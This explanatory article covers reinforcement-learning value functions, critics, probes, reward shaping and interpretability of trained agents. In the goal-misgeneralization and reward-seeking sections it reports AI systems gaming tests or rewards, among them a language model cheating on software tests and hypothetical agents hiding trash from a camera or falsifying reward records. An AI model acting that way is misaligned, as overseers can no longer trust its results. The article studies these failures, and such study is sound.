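# Reading value estimates and reward predictions inside trained AI agents

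## Rewards, value functions and the parts of an agent that estimate them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the agent more likely to take actions that led to high reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and Atari games, to control simulated robots and, since about 2020, to shape the answers of language models.

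Many of these agents also contain numbers that estimate the reward still to come. A recurring question in this subject is whether such an estimate shows the agent's pursued goal, meaning the outcome its behaviour steers towards even when circumstances change, or only what some part of the agent was trained to predict. If the estimate jumps whenever a door comes into view, the agent may be pursuing the door, but the jump doesn't establish this. Training fitted the estimate to predict reward, and an agent can contain a good predictor of reward while its behaviour steers towards something else.

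### Reward, return and value

Reward is the number that training assigns to a step or to a finished output. A robot in a maze might get 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step; a chess program might get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The return is the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an exit reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

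Three further quantities build on the return. Each depends on a policy, the rule that gives the probability of every action in every state.

- The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.
- The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

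A state's value depends on the agent's policy as well as on the rewards. For example, the shortest way home might be a path along the edge of a cliff. With the same rewards, the states on that path have high value for a sure-footed walker but low value for one who takes one step in ten at random, because sooner or later a random step goes over the edge.

An agent has no table of true values and must learn estimates from experience. It can wait until the episode ends and move its estimate towards the return that actually followed (Monte Carlo learning). Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After each step it compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one, which consists of the reward that just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The gap between them is the TD error, which neuroscientists know as the reward prediction error:

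δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the robot's estimate for a corridor is 0.50. It steps to a junction with an estimate of 0.80 and receives no reward. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.22. With a learning rate of 0.1, the corridor's estimate rises by 0.022, to 0.522. It rose because the junction's estimate was high, so if the 0.80 was wrong, part of that error has spread to the corridor's estimate.

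### How a critic trains an actor

An actor-critic agent divides the work. The actor, or policy, chooses actions, and the critic estimates value. The two are often output layers on one shared network body, and the critic's layer is then the value head. A widely used algorithm of this type is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. One round of training goes like this:

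1. The actor runs in the environment for a fixed number of steps, while the program stores the states, actions and rewards.
2. The critic gives a value for every stored state.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for every action taken. The crudest estimate is the TD error of that single step. PPO usually adds the TD errors of later steps as well, and multiplies the error that lies k steps ahead by (γλ)ᵏ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
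4. An optimizer adjusts the actor so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so. PPO limits the size of the change: with the usual setting, once a probability has moved about 20 per cent in the favoured direction, moving it further earns nothing.
5. The optimizer also adjusts the critic, to shrink the squared gap between its values and a target built from the observed rewards.

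In the maze, the 0.22 from the corridor would both raise the critic's estimate for the corridor and, used as a one-step advantage, make the move to the junction more likely next time.

An actor can learn from returns directly, but a critic makes its updates less noisy by providing a baseline to subtract from the returns. If two actions bring returns of 10 and 12, raw returns would push the probabilities of both upwards. Subtracting a baseline of 11 pushes the worse action's probability down and the better one's up. The subtraction doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline b(s) doesn't depend on the action. The baseline's average contribution is b(s) times the gradient of the summed action probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

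When λ = 1, the TD errors add up to the full observed return minus the critic's value, so the critic is purely a baseline. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that a poorly trained critic then makes the updates noisier without biasing them. Even if the critic were badly wrong about some class of states, training would still, on average, push the actor towards real reward. When λ is below 1, the critic's estimates replace part of the return, and its errors can bias the actor's updates. How closely the actor and critic agree therefore depends partly on λ, which nobody can see by looking at the finished agent.

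### Estimates that steer and estimates that only train

Step 1 above involves the actor alone, and so does everything the agent does after training. An engineer can delete a PPO critic and the agent will act exactly as before. One qualification applies to agents with a shared body. Their training combines the actor's objective and the critic's error in a single loss, so the work of predicting value shapes features that the actor also uses. Deleting the value head still changes no action, but without it the body would have developed differently. (In their simulated-robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues kept the two networks separate.)

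A Q-learning agent has no separate actor. It estimates Q for each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate, except for occasional random moves for exploration. Raising the estimate for another action far enough therefore changes what the agent does. The training target for each estimate is the reward plus the discounted Q of the best next action.

Tree search also uses value estimates while the agent is deciding. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, examine possible continuations before each move, and a value network helps direct the search towards promising positions. Agents with a world model, a learned network that predicts what follows an action, differ in whether they use predicted rewards and values while deciding. MuZero uses them in its search, whereas Dreamer uses them to train an actor that then acts without them.

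In Q-learning and search agents, value estimates influence actions by construction, whereas showing that a PPO critic's estimates do so requires separate evidence. Even where this influence exists, it doesn't follow that the estimates reveal a goal, since they are still forecasts that training fitted to the situations it happened to contain.

### Language models in the same terms

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms defined above, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete. For mathematics or code, a program can check the result. For most other tasks, developers use a reward model, a separate network trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs. The reward model is used in training and normally isn't used when the finished model answers a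 user, unless the operator uses it to choose among several drafts.

PPO was for some years the standard way to train on such scores. It adds a critic, typically a copy of the language model with a value head that estimates, at each token, the expected final reward given the text so far. These estimates are meant to track how well the answer is going, but *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes "value flattening", in which critics distinguish between different answers but fail to track changes in value within a single answer.

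A critic can still hold a lot of information about whether an answer will succeed. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a critic and used its output as the reward in place of a checker. When the output was used as a continuous reward, accuracy was higher than with ordinary PPO and a checker. When it was converted to a yes-or-no signal, accuracy matched ordinary PPO and training was more stable. The same critic scored unfinished answers about as accurately as finished ones. That is compatible with flattening if a critic's estimate for the whole answer is set early and then hardly changes, though the two papers studied different critics. The experiments covered only mathematics and one model family with 4 billion parameters.

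*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that value estimates used as a baseline resist reward hacking (high scores obtained through flaws in the scoring) because a baseline leaves the training objective unchanged in expectation. When a critic supplies the reward instead, its errors become part of the objective the actor is trained to maximize.

A critic's output may also differ from the agent's own expectation because the critic may have information that the actor lacks. Venkatraman and colleagues deliberately gave critics such information. In one of their tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model filled in a Sudoku one cell at a time while its critic also received the solved grid. Training worked better with the better-informed critic than with an ordinary one in all four of their experiments, and the gain was largest on Sudoku. A low value in the Sudoku task may mean that the partial grid contradicts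 the solution, which the model filling it in could not see.

Many developers have since dropped the critic. *CATPO* (2026) lists instability and overhead as drawbacks of PPO's learned value function, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a critic is typically as large as the model it helps to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The standard version then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token in an answer receives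 the same advantage, and GRPO doesn't need to keep an extra copy of the model in memory. Because GRPO trains no state-by-state value estimate, an outside reader has none to inspect afterwards.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a critic or a separate reward model. Its only readable score is an implicit reward, calculated by comparing the probabilities that the tuned model and a reference model give to an answer.

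### Probes and control tasks

If an agent has no value output, researchers can still look for a value estimate in its activations, the numbers its layers produce as it runs. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from another network's activations. To probe for value, they run the agent through many episodes, save one layer's activations at each step, and label each step with the return that followed. They then fit the probe, often a linear regression, to this data and test it on episodes it has not seen.

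A successful probe shows that the quantity can be recovered from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. For example, the first layers of a game-playing network may retain nearly everything on the screen, including the number of remaining lives. A probe can then decode that number even if the agent plays the same way with one life as with three. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a warning that complex probes in particular may infer features the network never uses. Simple probes reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, because a network may also leave easily extracted information unused.

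The probe may also learn to do the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) noted in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task on top of them. To check for this, they devised control tasks, which keep the inputs and the set of possible labels but give each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

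The main test case was part-of-speech tagging from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, which uses random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one was nearly as good at random labels as at real ones. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real-task accuracy only to 97.2 and raised selectivity to 16.6.

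The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which is probably too generous. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is an odd comparison because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed label in the control, so a lookup table solves the control about as well as any method can. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when the activations came from a randomly initialized model. The control score therefore depends partly on the representation and doesn't isolate the probe's capacity.

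A control for a value probe could assign each room in the maze a random number in place of its value and fit the same kind of probe to those numbers. If the control probe does nearly as well as the original, the original's success may show little more than that the activations identify the room. If the original does clearly better, that shows only that value information is present in the activations. To test whether the agent uses this information, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the agent's choices change.

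### Readable quantities by type of agent

The last column of the table concerns the finished agent. A "no" there is compatible with a large influence during training.

| Agent | Readable quantity | Training target | Influences action at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agent | Q for each action | Reward plus discounted best next Q | Yes: the agent takes the action with the highest Q |
| PPO agent in games or robotics | V from the critic | Return, observed or partly estimated | No |
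| AlphaZero | V from the value network | Final result of self-play games | Yes, through tree search |
| MuZero | Predicted reward and value | Observed rewards and later returns | Yes, through tree search |
| Dreamer | Predicted reward and value | Observed rewards; returns along imagined sequences | No: the actor acts alone |
| Language model trained with PPO | Critic's value at each token; reward model's score | Final reward; human or AI preferences | Normally no, for both |
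| Language model trained with GRPO | No critic; reward model's score, if training used one | Human or AI preferences | Normally no |
| Language model trained with DPO | Implicit reward | Preferred answers over rejected ones | Indirectly: the model's probabilities choose the tokens, but nothing computes the score |
| Any network with a probe | Whatever the researcher decodes, such as expected return | The researcher's labels | Unknown without an intervention |

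## What a value function does and does not determine about a goal

Some limits on reading a goal from a value function would remain even if the critic made no errors. If the values are exactly right for the agent's policy, and a reader knows how the environment responds to each action, the reader can calculate the reward behind the values, but it is harder to infer from that reward the goal the agent pursues.

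### Recovering the reward from exact values

The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows. This identity is the Bellman equation. Moving one term across gives the expected reward of a step:

r(s) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here E is the average over the actions the policy might take in s and the states s′ that might follow. So the reader needs the policy, the discount factor γ and the environment's dynamics (the probability of each next state after each action), as well as V.

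An agent always walks right along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching cell 4, where the episode ends, and nothing on the other steps. With γ = 0.9, the values in cells 0 to 3 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Cell 4 has value 0 because no reward can follow. For the step from cell 2 to cell 3, the formula gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and it also gives 0 for the earlier steps. For the step from cell 3 to cell 4, it gives 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the formula recovers the actual reward on every step.

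The calculation covers only the steps that the policy takes. If the designer also gave a reward of 5 for moving left from cell 2, this agent's values would stay the same, because it never moves left. Knowing that the policy is optimal gives only an upper bound on the leftward reward. Moving left from cell 2 and then walking right again is worth the leftward reward plus 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. If the policy is optimal, this total can't exceed cell 2's value of 0.9, so the leftward reward is at most 0.171. A reader who has the action values Q can use r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)] to calculate the average reward of every action, including those the agent never takes.

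Small errors in V make the formula return rewards that don't exist. If a critic gave cell 3 a value of 0.95 instead of 1, the formula would return a reward of 0.045 for entering cell 3 and 0.95 for entering cell 4. Using the wrong γ causes similar errors. With 0.95 instead of 0.9, every step before the last appears to carry a small penalty.

### Different values, same goal

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives an agent little to learn from, so designers often add bonuses for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can lead to unintended behaviour. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

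The slides explain a paper of the same title, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such failures to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form uses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state and 0 to states where the episode ends. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting, a cyclist who completes a circle returns to the same potential, so the bonuses and penalties along the way cancel. With discounting, the bonuses of a whole episode add up as follows:

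[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term but one cancels, whatever path the agent takes. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The ranking of the actions doesn't change, so exactly the same policies are optimal as before. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens that result by treating the shaping term as a gradient, like the slopes of a height map. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so the absolute size of a value carries no information about the goal either.

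If the potential equals V itself, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 in the corridor earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the final step earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A leftward move from cell 2 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent's value is now 0 in every cell, but walking right is still the best policy because every leftward move earns a negative reward. The inversion correctly recovers a reward of 0 for every step the agent takes, but someone who saw only the values could not tell where the agent is heading.

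Other potentials produce other values. In the last row of the table, the value falls at every step towards the goal.

| Potential Φ in cells 0 to 3 | Values in cells 0 to 3 | Rewards for stepping right from cells 0 to 3 | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Right |
| Equal to V | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Right |
| −0.271, −0.09, 0.09, 0.271 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 0.19, 0.171, 0.154, 0.729 | Right |

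A designer can give cells 0 to 3 any values without changing the best move by setting Φ to the old values minus the desired ones. A reader can therefore take a rising value as a sign that the agent is approaching the goal only if they know what reward the critic learned from, including any bonuses.

The flat case matters in practice. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Ng and colleagues themselves suggested using the optimal value function as the potential, because the agent would then have less left to learn. For a single task this is circular, because finding that function requires solving the task first, but designers can approximate it. For a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves succeed 80 per cent of the time, Klassen describes a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is a rough estimate of V. The better the estimate,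 the flatter the critic's values become.

### Same values, different goals

Shaping changes the values without changing the goal. The goal can also change while the values stay the same, which matters more for anyone trying to learn what an agent pursues.

Suppose a lamp stood in cell 4 in every training episode. The agent may have learned to go to cell 4 or to go to the lamp. A reward of 1 for reaching the cell and a reward of 1 for reaching the lamp produce the same values, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. So does a reward of 0.3 for the cell and 0.7 for the lamp. Inverting the values recovers a reward of 1 on the last step but can't determine how much of it comes from each feature, and more episodes with the lamp in cell 4 wouldn't help.

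If the designer moves the lamp to cell 0 and starts the agent in cell 2, but still rewards only reaching cell 4, an agent that pursues the lamp walks left and stays at cell 0. Its exact value function is 0 in every cell, because this policy never reaches cell 4. A critic trained further in the new layout would settle on those zeros and be perfectly accurate, even though the agent still pursues the lamp and reaches it.

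The value function V measures only the designer's reward. An agent pursuing a different goal can therefore have a high value if it collects that reward as a by-product, or a low value even while it is succeeding at its own goal.

Before any further training, the old critic's output in the new layout depends on whether its estimate came to track the lamp or the cell. Nothing in the original training data ensures that the actor and the critic track the same one, even if they share a network body.

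*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) uses a formal definition of this kind of failure, goal misgeneralization. If R is the designer's reward, an agent misgeneralizes when its policy is close to optimal for both R and some other reward R′ in the training environments, but close to optimal only for R′ in changed environments. In the CoinRun video game, R is given for reaching a coin and R′ for reaching the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always lay during training. The definition concerns only behaviour. It requires the agent to act competently in the new environment, which separates a wrong goal from confusion, but it doesn't require R′ to appear anywhere inside the network.

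### What an agent's choices reveal about its values

An agent without a critic still has action probabilities, and under one condition they contain its advantages. Some training methods add a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, with a weight τ, the temperature. The policy that is optimal for reward and bonus together is soft-optimal, and it obeys

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Q and V are here "soft" versions that count future randomness bonuses as well as rewards, and V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), a smoothed maximum over the actions. The right-hand side is the advantage divided by the temperature, so multiplying the log-probability by τ gives the advantage.

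Suppose a soft-optimal agent in some state goes right with probability 0.847 and left with probability 0.153. If the temperature τ is 0.1, going right is worth 0.1 × log(0.847/0.153) = 0.171 more than going left. If τ is 1, the same probabilities imply a difference of 1.71. A reader who doesn't know the temperature can work out the order of the actions and the relative sizes of the gaps between their values, but not the scale of those gaps.

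This relation between log-probabilities and advantages holds only if the policy is the actual optimum of an objective with a randomness bonus, which ordinary PPO does not guarantee. Without the bonus, PPO can keep pushing the better action's probability towards 1 while that action's advantage over the alternative stays at 0.171, so the log-probabilities partly reflect how long training lasted. DPO's implicit reward rests on a variant of this relation.

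Even when the condition holds, the advantages don't determine the reward. Combining the relation with the Bellman equation gives

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The policy determines the first term, but V is unknown, and we can substitute any function for it. Each choice gives a reward for which the policy is soft-optimal. Any two of these rewards differ by exactly a potential-based shaping term, so behaviour can't rule out either the flat or the falling values in the corridor example.

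Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out this kind of ambiguity for many sources of evidence. They ask which changes to a reward function would leave a given piece of evidence exactly as it is. Those changes are what the evidence can't settle, even with unlimited data. Their results for values and policies, in a known environment, are these:

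| Exact knowledge of | Leaves open |
|---|---|
| Q for every state and action | How an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| A soft-optimal policy and its temperature | The same, and any potential-based shaping |
| All optimal policies | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal in this environment |

The ambiguity in the first row matters when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either room and a reward of 2 in A and 0 in B have the same average, so they produce the same Q. An agent that faces only this environment can confuse them without losing any reward. But if the environment is changed so that the action always leads to B, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version: wherever the new environment changes an action's outcome probabilities,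 a reward that fitted the old Q perfectly can have any average. The theorem applies when the reward can depend on the state the action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, an exact Q determines it completely.

Shaping is the least harmful of the three ambiguities because it preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. A shaped reward changes V, but after a rebuild an optimal agent would go to the same places as it would with the unshaped reward. The other two ambiguities can hide a difference in what an agent would do. Skalse and colleagues suggest that evidence from several environments could reduce them, and moving the lamp provides such evidence.

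These theorems apply when the quantities are known exactly, the number of states is finite, and the assumption about how the policy arose is correct. A trained network meets none of these conditions exactly, so its reward is harder to identify in practice than the table implies.

### Whether agents come to pursue reward itself

With the lamp in cell 4, the goals "reach the cell", "reach the lamp" and "get reward" were all compatible with training. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we should not expect reinforcement learning to favour "get reward", even though the training algorithm works to increase reward. The argument applies to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly and use no world model. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

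Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and the algorithm makes the preceding actions more likely in similar situations. The robot's network was probably processing trash, bins and arm movements at the time, so the update strengthens those computations. This works even if the network has no representation of reward. The robot may later gain an accurate understanding of the button. But its training has strengthened trash-clearing, and by that standard pressing the button is a bad plan, because it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing trash.

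Turner accepts that training selects for agents that get high reward, but denies that such agents must therefore pursue reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that pursue food and mates rather than fitness itself. Turner argues that textbook theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy don't support the inference either, because they require the agent to explore far more than any real agent can. For example, an agent that never tries a reward button never gets the update that would make pressing it likely.

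That is a good argument against treating reward-seeking as true by definition. It is weaker as a forecast, partly because rewards and tasks rarely match perfectly. If the person with the button judges by camera, the robot gets the same reward for putting trash behind the sofa as for putting it in the bin. A robot that pursues clean rooms will sometimes do extra work for no extra reward, and training will favour one that doesn't. Such errors make the intended goal a less likely result of training, but they don't favour reward over a goal like "no trash visible on camera", which fits the record just as well.

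Evidence from language models has the same problem. In a review below Turner's essay, Järviniemi agrees that reward-seeking isn't true by definition but considers it very likely in some form, and cites the way Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, cheated on software tests. But if passing tests earned reward in training, a model that pursues passing tests and one that pursues reward would both cheat. Language models do weaken one part of Turner's case, which the essay doesn't examine. Pretraining on text gives them a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reward-directed computations may already exist for training to strengthen.

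The discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) makes a more fundamental reply, arguing that a simple training method can produce a network that runs a more sophisticated learning procedure of its own. In its example, a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network with no input learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if the designer swaps the levers after training. The same training method can give a different result when the network has memory and receives the history of its rewards as input. After a swap, that network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches without further training, because it has learned to infer which lever currently gives a reward.

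This example refutes any claim that PPO-like methods can't produce agents that use reward to choose their actions. In such an agent, an internal estimate of reward could well help select the action, so it would be worth looking for. But the example doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the levers involve no task apart from the reward. To test for a reward optimizer, the designer would have to offer a choice between, say, a lever that gives reward and a way to falsify the reward record.

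Turner's argument does not cover agents that search or plan. Examples in the thread are AlphaGo's search and the practice of keeping whichever of a language model's drafts a reward model scores highest. Both select using a learned estimate of reward, which can differ from the reward itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned world model and judges its plans with a learned reward predictor. If the predictor is systematically biased, improving the rest of the world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

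## Methods for reading a critic: value traces, controlled comparisons and attribution

A trained critic's value estimates are approximate, but researchers can find out which features of a situation they depend on. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses several methods to do this for a single agent that plays the video game CoinRun.

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and pits of lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't rely on a memorized route. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin. The critic's output therefore estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced slightly for the time this will take (γ = 0.999).

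Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, after which it fails about one level in 200. Its network has no memory and receives one 64-by-64-pixel image, with the agent's speed drawn in a corner. Five convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in the image, are followed by two more layers and then ten outputs, one for the value and nine for action scores. The actor and critic share everything except the last layer.

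### Value traces

A value trace is a plot of the critic's output at every step of an episode. The reader checks what was on the screen wherever the line jumps. If the values were exact, the TD error would average zero, so a large error means either that something unlikely happened or that the critic was wrong. Hilton and colleagues searched for such steps with the discounted sum of TD errors that PPO uses as its advantage.

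At one step the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent and then fell back. The network had registered a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. At another step the estimate dropped from 94 to 85 per cent because the network registered the agent itself, crouching against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. The trace showed when the errors occurred, but finding their causes required the attribution method described below.

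Traces are easy to misread when the agent can collect each reward only once. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. In the episode they plot, the estimate starts high, falls as the agent completes achievements, and is very low from about step 300 until the agent finds a diamond at step 610. The agent had little left to earn by then, but a reader who expected value to rise with success would think it was failing.

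The same agent ended 69 per cent of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, whereas running out of food or water costs health. In 72 per cent of those cases, the critic's output was negative just before the agent stepped in. Once the agent has no other rewards left to earn, further play can have negative value, because losing a health point and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ = −0.018. This incentive explains the behaviour well enough without the term "depressed", which Naderi and colleagues use for such states. When they trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava. The critic's negative output was a forecast and, because this was a PPO agent, had no role in choosing the step into the lava.

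### Comparing states that differ in one feature

A value trace can't show which feature the critic is responding to when several appear together, as the coin and long walls do at the end of every CoinRun level. To find out, a researcher can change one feature and run the critic on both versions of the observation, for example a screen with and without its coin. Crafter is well suited to this because the agent can receive observations as symbols instead of pixels, so a researcher can edit one symbol without changing the rest.

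Naderi and colleagues used such edits to find out how a critic without memory could track the remaining reward. They suspected that it used the inventory, the list of tools and materials the agent carries. From each of 10,000 episodes, they took one observation a fifth of the way through and another four fifths through, then swapped the inventories. In 89 per cent of episodes, the critic's estimate for both observations was lower with the late inventory than with the early one. The estimate therefore depends on the inventory, which serves as a rough record of rewards already collected.

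Naderi and colleagues also tested the critic on diamonds, which the agent can mine only with an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states from just before the agent first mined a diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both had the highest value in 95.6 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent if the order were random. The test is too weak to support their conclusion that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectable, because a critic that always added 0.5 for a diamond and 0.2 for a pickaxe would also pass. A better test is whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't.

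Their test for water does make such a comparison. In 82 per cent of states, visible water raised the estimate most when the agent was low on both health and water.

These comparisons show that a feature changes the estimate, but the edits have side effects. The researchers replaced each diamond with stone, which the agent can also mine. Some edited states, such as an early landscape with a late inventory, may rarely occur in play, so the critic would have had little training on them. All the results come from one training run.

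### Attribution by perturbation

In a controlled comparison, the researcher has to choose the feature in advance. Attribution methods instead score every part of the input, usually as a heat map called a saliency map. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and recorded how far the critic's output moved. If I is the original screen and I′ the screen with the patch blurred, the patch's score is

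S = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

A separate map for the actor uses the action scores in place of V. Each patch's score squares the change caused by blurring, so it doesn't show the direction of that change. A patch scores 0.02 whether blurring it lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.7 or raises it from 0.7 to 0.9.

The actor and critic shared a network, but their maps generally highlighted different regions. In Breakout, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it. The actor's map highlighted the ball and paddle, while the critic's highlighted the part of the wall where the tunnel would go. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien while the agent was aiming, and the critic's map highlighted it once the agent had fired and a reward was coming. The critic's map is therefore a poor guide to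 what the agent uses to choose its next action.

To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert and displayed the expert's most likely action as a few pixels at the top of the screen. Control agents received random pixels there. The two groups seemed to play alike, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. The method can therefore detect a strong dependence on a known part of the screen.

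### Attribution to hidden features

Hilton and colleagues attributed the value to activations in the third convolutional layer, which responded to whole objects. They did this in three stages:

1. For a few thousand screens, they calculated each activation's contribution to the value.
2. They compressed these contributions from the layer's 32 channels into a few directions. For this they used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns without negative entries.
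3. They looked at the image patches that activated each direction most strongly and named the directions by hand. One set of four came out as buzzsaw, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right.

Stage 1 uses a method called integrated gradients. A plain gradient shows how the output responds to a small change in an activation, so it can miss a contribution that has levelled off. For example, if the output rises one for one with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an activation of 3 is 0, although the activation has raised the output by 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as all activations grow from 0 to their actual size, then multiplies the average by the activation. In this example the average gradient is ⅓, so the contribution is ⅓ × 3 = 1. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual value and the value the network would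 give if the whole layer were zero.

Coins usually contributed positively and enemies negatively, but some contributions had an unexpected sign. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when features occur together. Suppose a coin and a long wall always appear at the end of a level, and the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate, but the second would make the wall look like a sign of failure. An attribution can therefore describe a network's arithmetic correctly and still mislead a reader about which features accompany success.

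The same ambiguity arises in simpler models when two features always occur together. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) fits a linear or quadratic value estimate to state features, which gives each feature a readable weight. In a small taxi game, the method identified having a passenger on board as a subgoal.

### Training diversity and readable features

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in agents that had trained on many levels, and mainly in the layer that responds to objects. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects but not the basic visual patterns or the rules of movement. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop interpretable features for a kind of detail, such as objects, if and only if training varies that detail enough.

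To test it, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many features they could interpret. The ratings ranged from 4 to 53 per cent for agents trained on 100 levels and from 70 to 96 per cent for agents trained on 100,000. Over the same increase in training levels, the share of unseen levels that the agents completed rose from about 63 to 99 per cent.

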